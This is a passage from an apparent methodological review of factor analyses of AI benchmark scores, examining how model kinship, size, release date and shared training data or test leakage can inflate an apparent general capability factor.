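The random tables in parallel analysis have independent rows, so Zhu's thresholds (1.79 and 1.57 for the first two eigenvalues) are right only for unrelated models. Suppose the 96 models came from six families of sixteen, with 80% of the variance on each benchmark lying between families, and the 12 benchmarks had no skill in common. The family averages would then account for 9.6 of the total variance of 12. They span at most five dimensions, which gives an average of at least 1.92 per dimension, so the largest eigenvalue must exceed 1.79. Chance spreads the variance unevenly, so typically about three eigenvalues would pass their thresholds, and the analyst would report three factors that reflect no skill.

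The ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness. It estimates uncertainty by redrawing models at random, with replacement, and repeating the analysis. Almost every redraw of the 96 models includes members of all six families, so the family averages barely change and a false factor reappears each time, which the analyst would take as a sign of stability.

A better bootstrap resamples whole families of models. In the example with two families, half of the resamples would contain the same family twice, and the correlation in those would fall from 0.8 to about zero. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, calculates its 95% confidence intervals by resampling model families. Intervals calculated this way become unreliable when there are only a handful of families.

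Parallel analysis can also account for kinship if the analyst changes how the random data are generated. For each benchmark separately, the analyst draws a random average for every family and a random deviation from it for every model, using the real family sizes and the benchmark's intraclass correlation. The simulated benchmarks share only the grouping of models into families. A factor in the real scores then has to explain more variance than a factor produced by kinship alone.

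The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family, but that requires deciding which models are related. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac, whose general factor came from 591 models, started with 3,862 and used a clustering algorithm to remove essentially redundant ones, which left 2,680. They later looked for models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, the usual measure of its size). This process removes near-copies, but two sizes of the same release could both stay, as could two fine-tunes with unrelated names.

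*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) grouped 148 models into 96 families by the first part of their names and kept the highest scorer in each. The effective dimensionality fell from 4.80 to 4.33. The drop could mean that related models had added false dimensions, but using fewer models or keeping only the best ones can also lower the figure. The paper also ran a parallel analysis of 19 models on seven benchmarks, in which not even the first eigenvalue passed its threshold of 2.42. The benchmarks may still have something in common that 19 models were too few to show.

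### Comparative methods in biology and linguistics

Related models, like related species, are not independent observations. Joseph Felsenstein described the problem for species in 1985. In his extreme case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty close relatives. Two traits could look strongly correlated across all forty species just because the ancestors of the two groups differed in both traits. Biologists have a way to deal with this while keeping all the data.

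Felsenstein's remedy, called independent contrasts, needs a family tree with branch lengths. The analyst starts with a pair of closest relatives, subtracts one's traits from the other's, and divides the differences by the square root of the branch length between them. This division puts close and distant pairs on the same scale. The analyst then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor and repeats the process down to the root. Twenty models in two families of ten would give 19 contrasts: nine within each family and one between the families. In the mathematics and reading example, the 18 contrasts within families would show no relationship on average. The gap between the families would affect only one contrast, instead of all twenty rows.

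Linguists have the same problem because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Macklin-Cordes (2022) argues in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* that balanced sampling discards most of the data without ever achieving independence, whereas comparative methods achieve independence using all the data.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much the choice of method can matter. He tested whether the number of people who speak a language correlates with the number of distinct sounds it has, across 1,182 languages, and whether a preference for prefixes correlates with a preference for prepositions, across 422. For each pair, he first treated languages as independent, then estimated separate correlations between and within language families.

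| | Population and sounds | Prefixes and prepositions |
|---|---|---|
| All languages treated as independent | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Between families | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Within families, using family groups | −0.07 | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) |
| Within families, using a family tree | −0.04 | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |

(Brackets show 95% credible intervals.) The correlation between population and sounds exists only between families. Jäger concludes that neither causes the other and that a third influence, probably geography combined with historical accident, affects both. The correlation between prefixes and prepositions also holds within families, so shared ancestry can't fully explain it. The first row shows both correlations but not this difference between them.

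The table also shows why a tree can be better than simple family groups, which left the second correlation within families almost undetermined. Family groups treat Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek, and languages in a recently formed family as no more closely related than those in an ancient one. For AI models, they would treat a compressed copy of a model and a separately trained larger version as equally close to the original.

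Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, checked their statistical models by simulating languages from them and comparing the variance within and between families with the variance in real languages. When they let each family follow its own rules of change, the simulated families differed far more from one another than real ones do. An analyst could test a null model for benchmark scores in the same way before relying on its thresholds.

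Jäger's approach, applied to benchmark scores, would produce one correlation matrix between model families and another within them, and an analyst could factor each. If a factor appears in both, differences between families can't be its only source. Some AI results already suggest that particular correlations would remain within families. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.97 among Qwen models alone between two Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a knowledge exam). This doesn't justify their conclusion that the overlap is a property of the benchmarks and not of the population, because Qwen models themselves differ in size and form smaller families of fine-tunes.

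Biologists have also combined the two techniques. *Phylogenetic Factor Analysis* (2017) assumes that a few independent factors, which change gradually along the branches of a family tree, generate the observed traits. The method estimates the uncertainty in the number of factors and can allow for uncertainty about the tree. It has been applied to flower development in columbines and fin shape in triggerfish. The analyst chooses the number of factors by comparing how probable the data are under each number, averaged over all possible parameter values (*Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics*, 2018). In *Principled, practical, flexible, fast* (2021), Hassler, Gallone and colleagues made the computation up to 500 times faster and automated most of the modelling choices.

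Such methods are harder to use on AI models for two reasons. A merged model has more than one parent, so the models' history is a network instead of a tree. Many developers also don't disclose what they built a model from.

### Inferring kinship from outputs

A model's outputs contain clues to its history, even when its developer keeps that history private. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics that compares how common different gene variants are in two populations. It treats models as populations, prompts as genes, and the possible continuations of a prompt as variants. The prompts are lines of mathematics or code cut off partway through. Each model continues each prompt many times, and the method compares only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide text into tokens differently.

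The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which the two models give a particular continuation, and each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. Suppose that, for a single prompt, one model continues with "then" 75% of the time and "also" 25% of the time, while another gives each half the time. The top of the fraction is 0.5, the bottom is 0.56, and the similarity is 0.89. Two models that never give the same continuation have a similarity of 0. Taking −log S turns similarity into a distance, and a standard algorithm called neighbour joining builds a tree from the distances.

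Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts with 32 continuations each gave a good balance between precision and the amount of text the models had to generate. They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the trees largely recovered the known families. For five Mistral models whose history was known, the branching pattern was exactly right. The distances between models also helped predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, so these measures of kinship contain information about performance.

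The method has become harder to apply as models have changed, because it relies on a model continuing a piece of text. Chat models answer the text instead, and reasoning models first produce hidden reasoning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reran the original code on 30 recent models. The rerun had to allow up to 32,768 tokens per response, because reasoning models return no visible text within the first few tokens.

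Similar outputs don't prove common descent either. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes another way of fingerprinting models. In the four cases where it didn't rank the true relative first, the model ranked above it was a sibling from the same base, a next-generation model or one linked to it through distillation (training on another model's outputs). These mistakes may do little harm in factor analysis, since such models are hardly independent anyway. Vocabulary overlap is a bigger problem, because the similarity expected from it alone was about five times higher for pairs of Qwen2.5 models than for pairs of Llama models. Without a correction, an analyst would treat some families as more closely related than they are.

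Kinship estimates can replace family labels in the earlier calculation. If Kx and Ky contain the correlations that kinship creates between every pair of models on benchmarks x and y, the effective number of models is n² divided by the sum of all the products KxKy. With equal families, the result is the same as before. The calculation would still require knowing how similarity in outputs translates into correlation in scores, which probably differs between benchmarks.

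### "AI Cartography" and the Open LLM Leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis to address pseudo-replication directly. It uses answers to individual questions from six benchmarks for 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paper points out that many entries are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a few base models, and that this dependence "inflates precision and biases structure toward dominant families". Only the second and third of the study's three parts include any control for where a model came from.

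The first part compares six possible structures for the answers. Fitting all 20,000 or so questions at once was impractical, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small sample from each benchmark, fitted every structure and repeated this 400 times. As a control, they also randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, keeping the number per benchmark the same. If a structure fits nearly as well after the shuffle, its fit depends little on which questions belong to which benchmark.

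| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | CFI after shuffling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One factor for all questions | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark factors that can correlate | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
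| Bifactor | A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers left out of the fitting. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because the correlated version predicted much worse, although it fit better. None of the six reaches the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95.

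The shuffled control weakens the case for the benchmark factors. Adding six of them to the general factor raises the CFI from 0.76 to 0.84, but adding six factors for random groups of questions raises it to 0.80, so nearly half of the improvement comes from the extra flexibility. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what questions have in common beyond the general factor.

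They also found that pairs of questions remained correlated after they had accounted for the factors, whichever factor structure they used. This violates the assumption that the parts of scores peculiar to each question are unrelated. They show mathematically that a trait missing from the analysis, such as skill at following a required answer format, would cause such correlations among all the questions it affects. Membership of a model family could act as a missing trait.

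Hardy and colleagues call the general factor "real and stable across item perturbations". This holds for changes to the questions, but both the repeated sampling and the shuffling used the same models every time. A general factor that came entirely from differences between model families would have passed both tests, because those differences would affect every sample of questions.

The second part divides the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks account for 43%, contributors for about 9%, architecture for 4%, and deployment (such as chat tuning, merging or compression) for 2%. Contributors are Hugging Face accounts, subdivided by whether the model and its base are still available. Most of the remaining variation comes from combinations of these sources or is unexplained. Contributors accounted for more variation than architecture however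 finely the researchers divided the categories, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (4–13% for contributors and 2–9% for architecture).

In an extended version that includes model size, about 40% of the variation is linked to size. That figure includes differences in the effect of size between benchmarks, contributors and architectures. The average effect of size alone accounts for 13.5%.

To measure how consistent the effect of size is, Hardy and colleagues used a reliability index:

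R = β² / (β² + variance of the slope)

where β is the average slope, meaning how much scores rise with the logarithm of size. For raw scores R is 0.53, so the slope varies across benchmarks, contributors and other groups by almost as much as its average value. For the general factor R is 0.97. It is tempting to conclude that the general factor reveals a law of size that raw scores obscure, but Hardy and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly interchangeable. Their calculation of the second uses the variation in the slope when the questions change and the models stay fixed. A value of 0.97 therefore shows that the slope hardly depends on which questions are used, and leaves open how much it would change in a different set of families.

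The third part re-estimates the general and benchmark factors while adjusting for size, deployment and contributor. It gives each contributor its own average level on the factors, so dozens of similar uploads from one account don't count as dozens of independent successes. The adjustments changed the top of the ranking most. Ranks on the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

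This control can't remove similarities between related models from different accounts. Hundreds of people have fine-tuned the same few base models, but the third part has no term for the base model, so it still treats their uploads as independent after accounting for size and deployment. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) split models into two halves, with no owner in both, and looked for questions on which a model family did unusually well or badly for its level. The patterns in the two halves agreed more than expected by chance on every benchmark, with median correlations from 0.31 to 0.59. This suggests that models in the same family share strengths and weaknesses that grouping by owner doesn't capture. Hardy and colleagues note that their method could include architecture in the same way as contributor, which would partly address the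 problem.

Adjusting for contributors can also remove real differences in skill. Some contributors upload better models because they have better data or training methods, and Hardy and colleagues regard this variation as information about training rather than mere noise. If a contributor's method improves a real skill, subtracting the contributor's average removes some of that improvement. After the adjustments for size and deployment, contributors still accounted for 3% of the variance in the estimated abilities, and the leaderboard data aren't enough to tell how much of that is skill.

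## Is the general factor a skill, or a record of model size and release date?

Differences in size and release date can produce a general factor in much the same way as kinship. Large models tend to beat small ones on almost every benchmark, and new models tend to beat old ones. A score matrix that mixes them will therefore show positive correlations throughout, even if the benchmarks are uncorrelated among models of the same size and age. When researchers subtract the effect of size or date, the general factor usually gets weaker but doesn't disappear. This result is hard to interpret because size and technical progress may be what gives models their skills.

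### Why a wide range of models strengthens the first factor

Suppose that scores on every benchmark rise by 20 points a year. Among models released on the same day, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent of scores on the others. If an analyst collects models spread evenly over W years, their release dates have a variance of W²/12, so the trend adds 20² × W²/12 to the variance of each benchmark and to the covariance between any two. For 12 benchmarks, this gives the following results.

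| Period covered | Correlation between any two benchmarks | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.08 | 15% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 31% |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 61% |
| 4 years | 0.84 | 86% |

Every row has the same benchmarks and the same pattern of differences between models released at the same time. Only the range of release dates changes, and widening it is enough to produce a dominant first factor in scores that otherwise have almost no structure. A wide range of model sizes has the same effect.

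Benchmark scores have risen steeply enough over time for this to matter. Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each of five benchmarks, and the yearly rise ranged from 9 points on MMLU to 34 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models.

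Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, each of which shared at least five models with every other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So, for example, a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for creating a single-number index.

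Epoch AI also warns that the correlations depend on which models took each benchmark. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in age that other benchmarks may rank some of them differently. Epoch AI adds that a wide spread of release dates helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models do differ, such as METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. We therefore can't use the median correlation of 0.68 to judge how closely mathematics and coding are related among models released at about the same time.

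*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that its 53 models also ranked about as consistently across different capabilities as within one, except in summarisation. The main findings held when the researchers separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, so the gap between old and new models is less likely to explain them. But each group covers a long period and includes both small and large models, so trends in release date and size could still affect the results in both.

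### How to subtract size or date

The usual remedy is residualisation, which means predicting each score from size or date and analysing only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose that mathematics scores, coding scores and the logarithm of model size all correlate with one another at 0.7. If all three are standardised, the best straight-line prediction of either score is 0.7 times size. Size then accounts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the covariance between the two scores, which leaves 0.21. Each score also loses 0.49 of its variance, which leaves 0.51. The correlation between the two sets of differences is

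(0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.21 / 0.51 = 0.41

This is called a partial correlation. It describes how closely mathematics and coding scores are correlated among models of the same size, provided the effect of size is linear.

Zhu writes out the same step for a whole battery. With release date standardised, the covariances that remain are

Σ_r = Σ − bbᵀ

where Σ holds the original correlations between benchmarks and b lists each benchmark's correlation with date. The entry of bbᵀ for benchmarks j and k is b_j × b_k, just as 0.7 × 0.7 was in the example. Because a single list of numbers generates the whole table, it has only one independent dimension, or a rank of one. If the general factor were nothing but a time trend, its loadings would be proportional to b, and the subtraction would remove it entirely. If it had no connection with date, b would be zero and nothing would change.

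A correlation between scores that remains after controlling for model size or release date is not necessarily evidence of a skill. Parameter count, for example, is an imperfect measure of scale, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of data. Suppose that scale, meaning both parameters and training data, is the only thing that mathematics and coding scores have in common, and that it correlates at 0.84 with each score and with parameter count. The two scores and parameter count will then all correlate with one another at about 0.7 (0.84 × 0.84). Controlling for parameter count will leave a correlation of 0.41 between the scores, even though only scale connects them.

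### Kearns's adjustment for size

Kearns made the most detailed attempt to separate the general factor from size. The data cover 19 subtasks of BBH and 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and identifying the shape that a piece of code would draw.

Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, so Kearns first fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask:

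score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score a model would get by guessing, α is the steepness of the curve, and β is the value of log n at which the curve is halfway between c and a perfect score. Model size accounted for 52% of the variance on the subtask it predicted best and 12% on the one it predicted worst, a logic puzzle about who is lying.

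Subtracting these predictions lowered the mean correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the number of factors that passed parallel analysis rose from five to six. Size therefore contributed to the general factor, but about three-quarters of the mean correlation remained. Some of what remained could still come from size, because Kearns fitted one curve per subtask for all models, while Hardy and colleagues found that the effect of size varies between contributors.

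Kearns then compared four factor models, each with five factors. In two of them, each factor has its own dependence on the logarithm of an AI model's size, plus a remainder. These two don't subtract size from the scores, so the factors can still correlate with it. Two of the four use transformed scores, and Kearns calls the one that also includes size the structured capabilities model.

| Scores | Size included | Common variance on the largest factors | RMSEA |
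|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | – | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes (structured model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

In the plain model (the first row), one factor accounts for 72% of the common variance. An S-shaped curve against the logarithm of AI model size explains 47% of the variance in that factor's scores (R² = 0.47). The structured model has no such dominant factor. Kearns concluded that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale", and extended this to the general factor Ilić and Gignac had reported.

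The third row is a serious problem for this conclusion. Its model doesn't include size, yet the common variance splits almost exactly as it does in the structured model. The plain and structured models differ in both the transformation and the inclusion of size, and the results suggest that the transformation accounts for the split.

The transformation, called a logit, reverses the S-shaped curve. Apart from constants, it replaces a score s with log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where c is the guessing rate. This stretches differences near the guessing rate and near a perfect score. If guessing would earn 20%, the gap between 21% and 30% becomes about five times as large as the gap between 50% and 59%. Models that barely beat guessing on a hard subtask therefore have much more influence on the correlations after the transformation. The transformation can also strengthen the general factor. When Zhu applied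 a logit to a different battery, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

The general factor is also too weakly related to model size to be only a proxy for it. Size leaves about half of the variance in the factor scores unexplained (R² = 0.47). Kearns reports that size accounted for 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, while Zhu gives a correlation of about 0.6, which would mean 36%. The factors in the structured model are no more independent of size, with R² values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42 for the three largest factors.

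Kearns has a better argument based on BIC, which weighs fit against complexity. On the transformed scores, including model size lowers BIC from 222,703 to 219,439, even though it adds five parameters. Size therefore clearly helps predict a model's factor scores. But we would expect this whether the factors merely measure size or are real skills that larger models have more of.

### Kearns's held-out test

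Kearns also tested whether the structured model's factors predict scores on new tasks better than principal components do. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had used principal components to forecast the performance of larger models. Kearns left out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimated factors and components from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a prediction of the missing subtask to the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The test is demanding because it requires extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones.

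The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

That p-value comes from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask is more sensitive and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. About 70% of the total advantage comes from one subtask, on working out when someone could have done something. Without that subtask, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

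Even if the structured model had clearly outperformed the principal component method, that would not have shown that including size helps, because the structured model also differs in using factors and in transforming the scores before extracting the factors. A better comparison would be with the model in the third row of the table, which differs from the structured model only in leaving out size. The much larger error for size alone is more informative, since it suggests that other benchmark scores contain useful information that parameter count doesn't.

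### Krakauer's adjustment for date

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish model sizes, so studies of these models adjust for release date instead. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had complete scores on the five main benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

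The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these 19 models' scores on the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, it accounted for 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one component. The 90% figure, with nearly equal loadings, implies a mean correlation of about 0.87 before the trend was removed. Krakauer gives 0.82, but that comes from a set of eight benchmarks. Models that scored above the time trend on one benchmark therefore tended to score above it on the others too.

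Krakauer also argues that the general factor itself weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers trying different approaches, such as specialised training for coding, after a period when they mostly built larger versions of the same design. Krakauer rules out time trends as the cause because the models within each period were released so close together.

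This argument is weak. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so release dates could have strengthened the earlier factor more, especially with MATH scores rising by 34 points a year. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores bunched near the top of the easier benchmarks would correlate less even if the underlying skills were as closely related as before. Seven models are also too few to measure the change, since a correlation of 0.71 estimated from that many has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The results are better evidence that a first component exists in both periods, since its eigenvalues (4.57 and 3.87) are well above the random-data thresholds of about 2.9.

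Krakauer also subtracted the first principal component itself, to look for patterns beyond the general factor. This time, seven of the ten correlations became negative. Krakauer interprets this as progress in one skill coming at the expense of another, but the method produces negative correlations automatically. When five benchmarks load equally on the first component, subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the remainders also vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

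Removing an outside variable, such as date, doesn't have this effect. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80 after removal of the first component, but at 0.47 after removal of the time trend instead. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that models get better at graduate-level science by getting worse at school mathematics. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests that future work remove the first component to see whether particular capabilities stand out, and that work would need to allow for this effect.

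### Zhu's adjustment for date

Zhu made a similar adjustment with more models and set the hypotheses in advance. The 421 configurations came from a snapshot of 548 taken on 6 July 2026, and the main results again come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Models' scores on this factor rose with release date along an S-shaped curve (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted a straight-line time trend from every benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis, and the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

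The fall of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with date having no effect on the share and with date accounting for nearly half of it. The fall also just missed the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance, and Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. Zhu had chosen that threshold believing that Kearns's correction for size lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%, but later acknowledged that this was a mistake.

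The result also depends on which models are included. Keeping only one row per base model reduces the data from 96 rows to 89, and the first factor's share then starts at 90.2% and falls by 24.1 points after adjustment. Among the 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), adjusting for date lowers the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowers it by only 9.3 points.

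The first factor's share falls less after adjusting for both release date and compute than after adjusting for date alone. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger, but overlap would only explain why adding compute makes little difference, not why the fall gets smaller. A likelier reason is that the share is a ratio. Before adjustment, the three factors account for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance, so the first factor's share is 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%. Halving all three would remove half the common variance but leave that percentage unchanged. Removing compute may shrink the smaller factors proportionally more than the first, which would raise the first factor's share again.

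The share is therefore a poor measure of how much of the general factor comes from release date. The average correlation before and after the adjustment would be easier to interpret. Parallel analysis gives a clearer result, because it still kept exactly one factor after Zhu removed the time trend.

### Does the adjustment remove real skill?

The main objection to all these adjustments is that size and progress can cause ability. Developers build larger models because they expect them to be more capable, and newer models benefit from better data and training methods. Adjusting for size or date, like adjusting for contributors, can therefore remove real skill, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

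The three correlations of 0.7 in the earlier example, where only scale connected the scores, could also come from a real reasoning skill. Suppose that size correlates at 0.84 with this skill and affects the scores only through it, and that the skill correlates at 0.84 with both mathematics and coding scores. Every observed correlation will again be 0.7, and subtracting size will again leave 0.41. But here the original correlation of 0.7 was entirely due to reasoning, and the adjustment has hidden a large part of it. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the three correlations alone which explanation is correct.

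School tests have a similar problem. Ten-year-olds read and calculate better than six-year-olds, so age strengthens the correlation between reading and arithmetic in a group of mixed ages. The older children's reading ability is a real skill, not just a proxy for age. But a teacher who wants to know whether good readers also tend to be good at arithmetic should compare children of the same age.

Zhu accepts this point and says the time trend includes real progress. The adjustment is meant to show what the benchmarks measure beyond what can be predicted from a model's release date. Kearns's structured model partly avoids over-adjustment because it lets size affect the factors instead of subtracting its effect from the scores. But it can't show that size causes skill, and Kearns says the results don't support causal claims.

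Whether to use the original scores or adjust them for model size or release date depends on the question. The original scores show whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, for whatever reason. That is enough for guessing how a model will do on an untested benchmark, when the models being compared vary as much in size and age as those in the data. Scores adjusted for size show whether a model that does unusually well for its size on one benchmark also does so on others, which is useful for comparing training methods. Scores adjusted for date show whether a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in one area tends to be ahead in others.

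Adjusting for only model size or only release date can leave the other's effect in place. Some models in Kearns's data may do well for their size because they are newer, and some in Zhu's may do well for their date because they are larger. A general factor that remained after both adjustments would be harder to attribute to scale or progress, but Zhu could adjust for both date and compute in only 58 models.

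### Comparing models from one release window

Another approach is to compare only models released within a few months of one another. Zhu recommends this for buyers, who usually choose between current models. It also avoids assuming that progress follows a straight line. Zhu's data fit an S-shaped curve slightly better, and subtracting a straight line from a curved trend leaves part of the trend in every benchmark's scores. That remainder can still produce correlations between benchmarks.

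Recent results suggest that different benchmarks still rank new models similarly. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) examined 44 AI systems released after the training cutoffs of two language models. The researchers tried to predict which of two systems would score higher on a given benchmark. Scores on other benchmarks gave the right order for 83% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and did at least eight percentage points better than release dates. Model size could still explain part of the result, since developers often release small and large versions of a model together.

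A narrow window can also make a real skill harder to detect, because correlations tend to fall when the models are more alike. This happened in the invented matrix when models P and T were left out. A weak general factor among very similar models therefore isn't good evidence against a shared skill.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, across 34 models, 29 of them from 2025 onwards. This correlation could be measured only when the models' scores varied enough on both benchmarks. Within companies that had at least four models in the data, the correlation was above 0.87. The paper suggests that something besides size connects the two scores, because models from one company varied less in size. But companies usually release models one after another,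 and the models improve over time, so with only a handful of models a time trend could produce the same result.

A better design would use models from many companies, all released within the same few months and similar in size, with benchmarks hard enough to separate them. If a general factor still appeared, neither size nor release date would be likely to explain it. Overlap in the models' training data still could.

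## Can shared training data create a factor?

Models from unrelated families can learn from the same text because developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites. Some developers also add practice questions that resemble benchmark tasks. If such material raises scores on several benchmarks, and only some models were trained on it, scores on those benchmarks will correlate even if the benchmarks don't share a skill.

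Suppose two benchmarks have no skill in common, but half of the models trained on a corpus that added 10 points to their scores on both. Apart from this effect, the scores are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 on each benchmark. The exposed models average 5 points above the overall mean on each benchmark and the others average 5 points below it, which raises each variance from 25 to 50 and the covariance from 0 to 25. The correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. If the corpus had the same effect on twelve such benchmarks, the first component would account for 54% of the variance, more than enough to pass parallel analysis with 96 models.

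The arithmetic is the same as for a gap between two families. But if half of the models in every family had trained on the corpus, the correlation would be 0.5 within each family too, so the corrections for related models, keeping one per family or using a family tree, would not remove it.

Shared training data can create a factor only if some models were exposed to it more than others. The benchmarks would not correlate if every model had gained the same 10 points, and the correlation would be about 0.26 if only one model in ten had gained them.

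### What models can have in common

Leaked test questions are the most obvious kind of exposure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways they can enter training data: web scrapes that include benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, fine-tuning data with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that developers can hardly guarantee their training data contains no close variant of a test question after repeated crawling, distillation and synthesis.

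In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of a leak experimentally. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four plausible options, and the right one depended on a secret that no model could work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the secrets for a different half of the tasks. Copies that had seen a task's secret scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on it than copies that hadn't. Copies without the secret scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gain varied with the model and the programming language, so no single correction would suit every leak.

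A leak from one benchmark doesn't necessarily create a factor. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions equivalent to test questions but worded differently. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. In the common-factor model, this gain belongs to the part of the score specific to one benchmark. A factor would appear only if the same models had seen leaks from several benchmarks, for example because their developers scraped the same sites or did little to filter out test questions.

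Practice on a task format affects more benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared base models trained before and after November 2023. It used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. Newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation when a model's answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag.

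The reverse change, removing the list of options from MMLU, cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the lead came from memorised questions, we would expect it to appear in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models are mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. That ability would raise scores throughout a multiple-choice battery such as Kearns's, and an analyst could easily mistake the resulting factor for "knowledge" or "reasoning".

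If several companies train their models on answers from the same strong model, a practice called distillation, those models may inherit its strengths in many subjects. The resulting factor would partly reflect which models were trained on those answers, even though the abilities they learned could be real.

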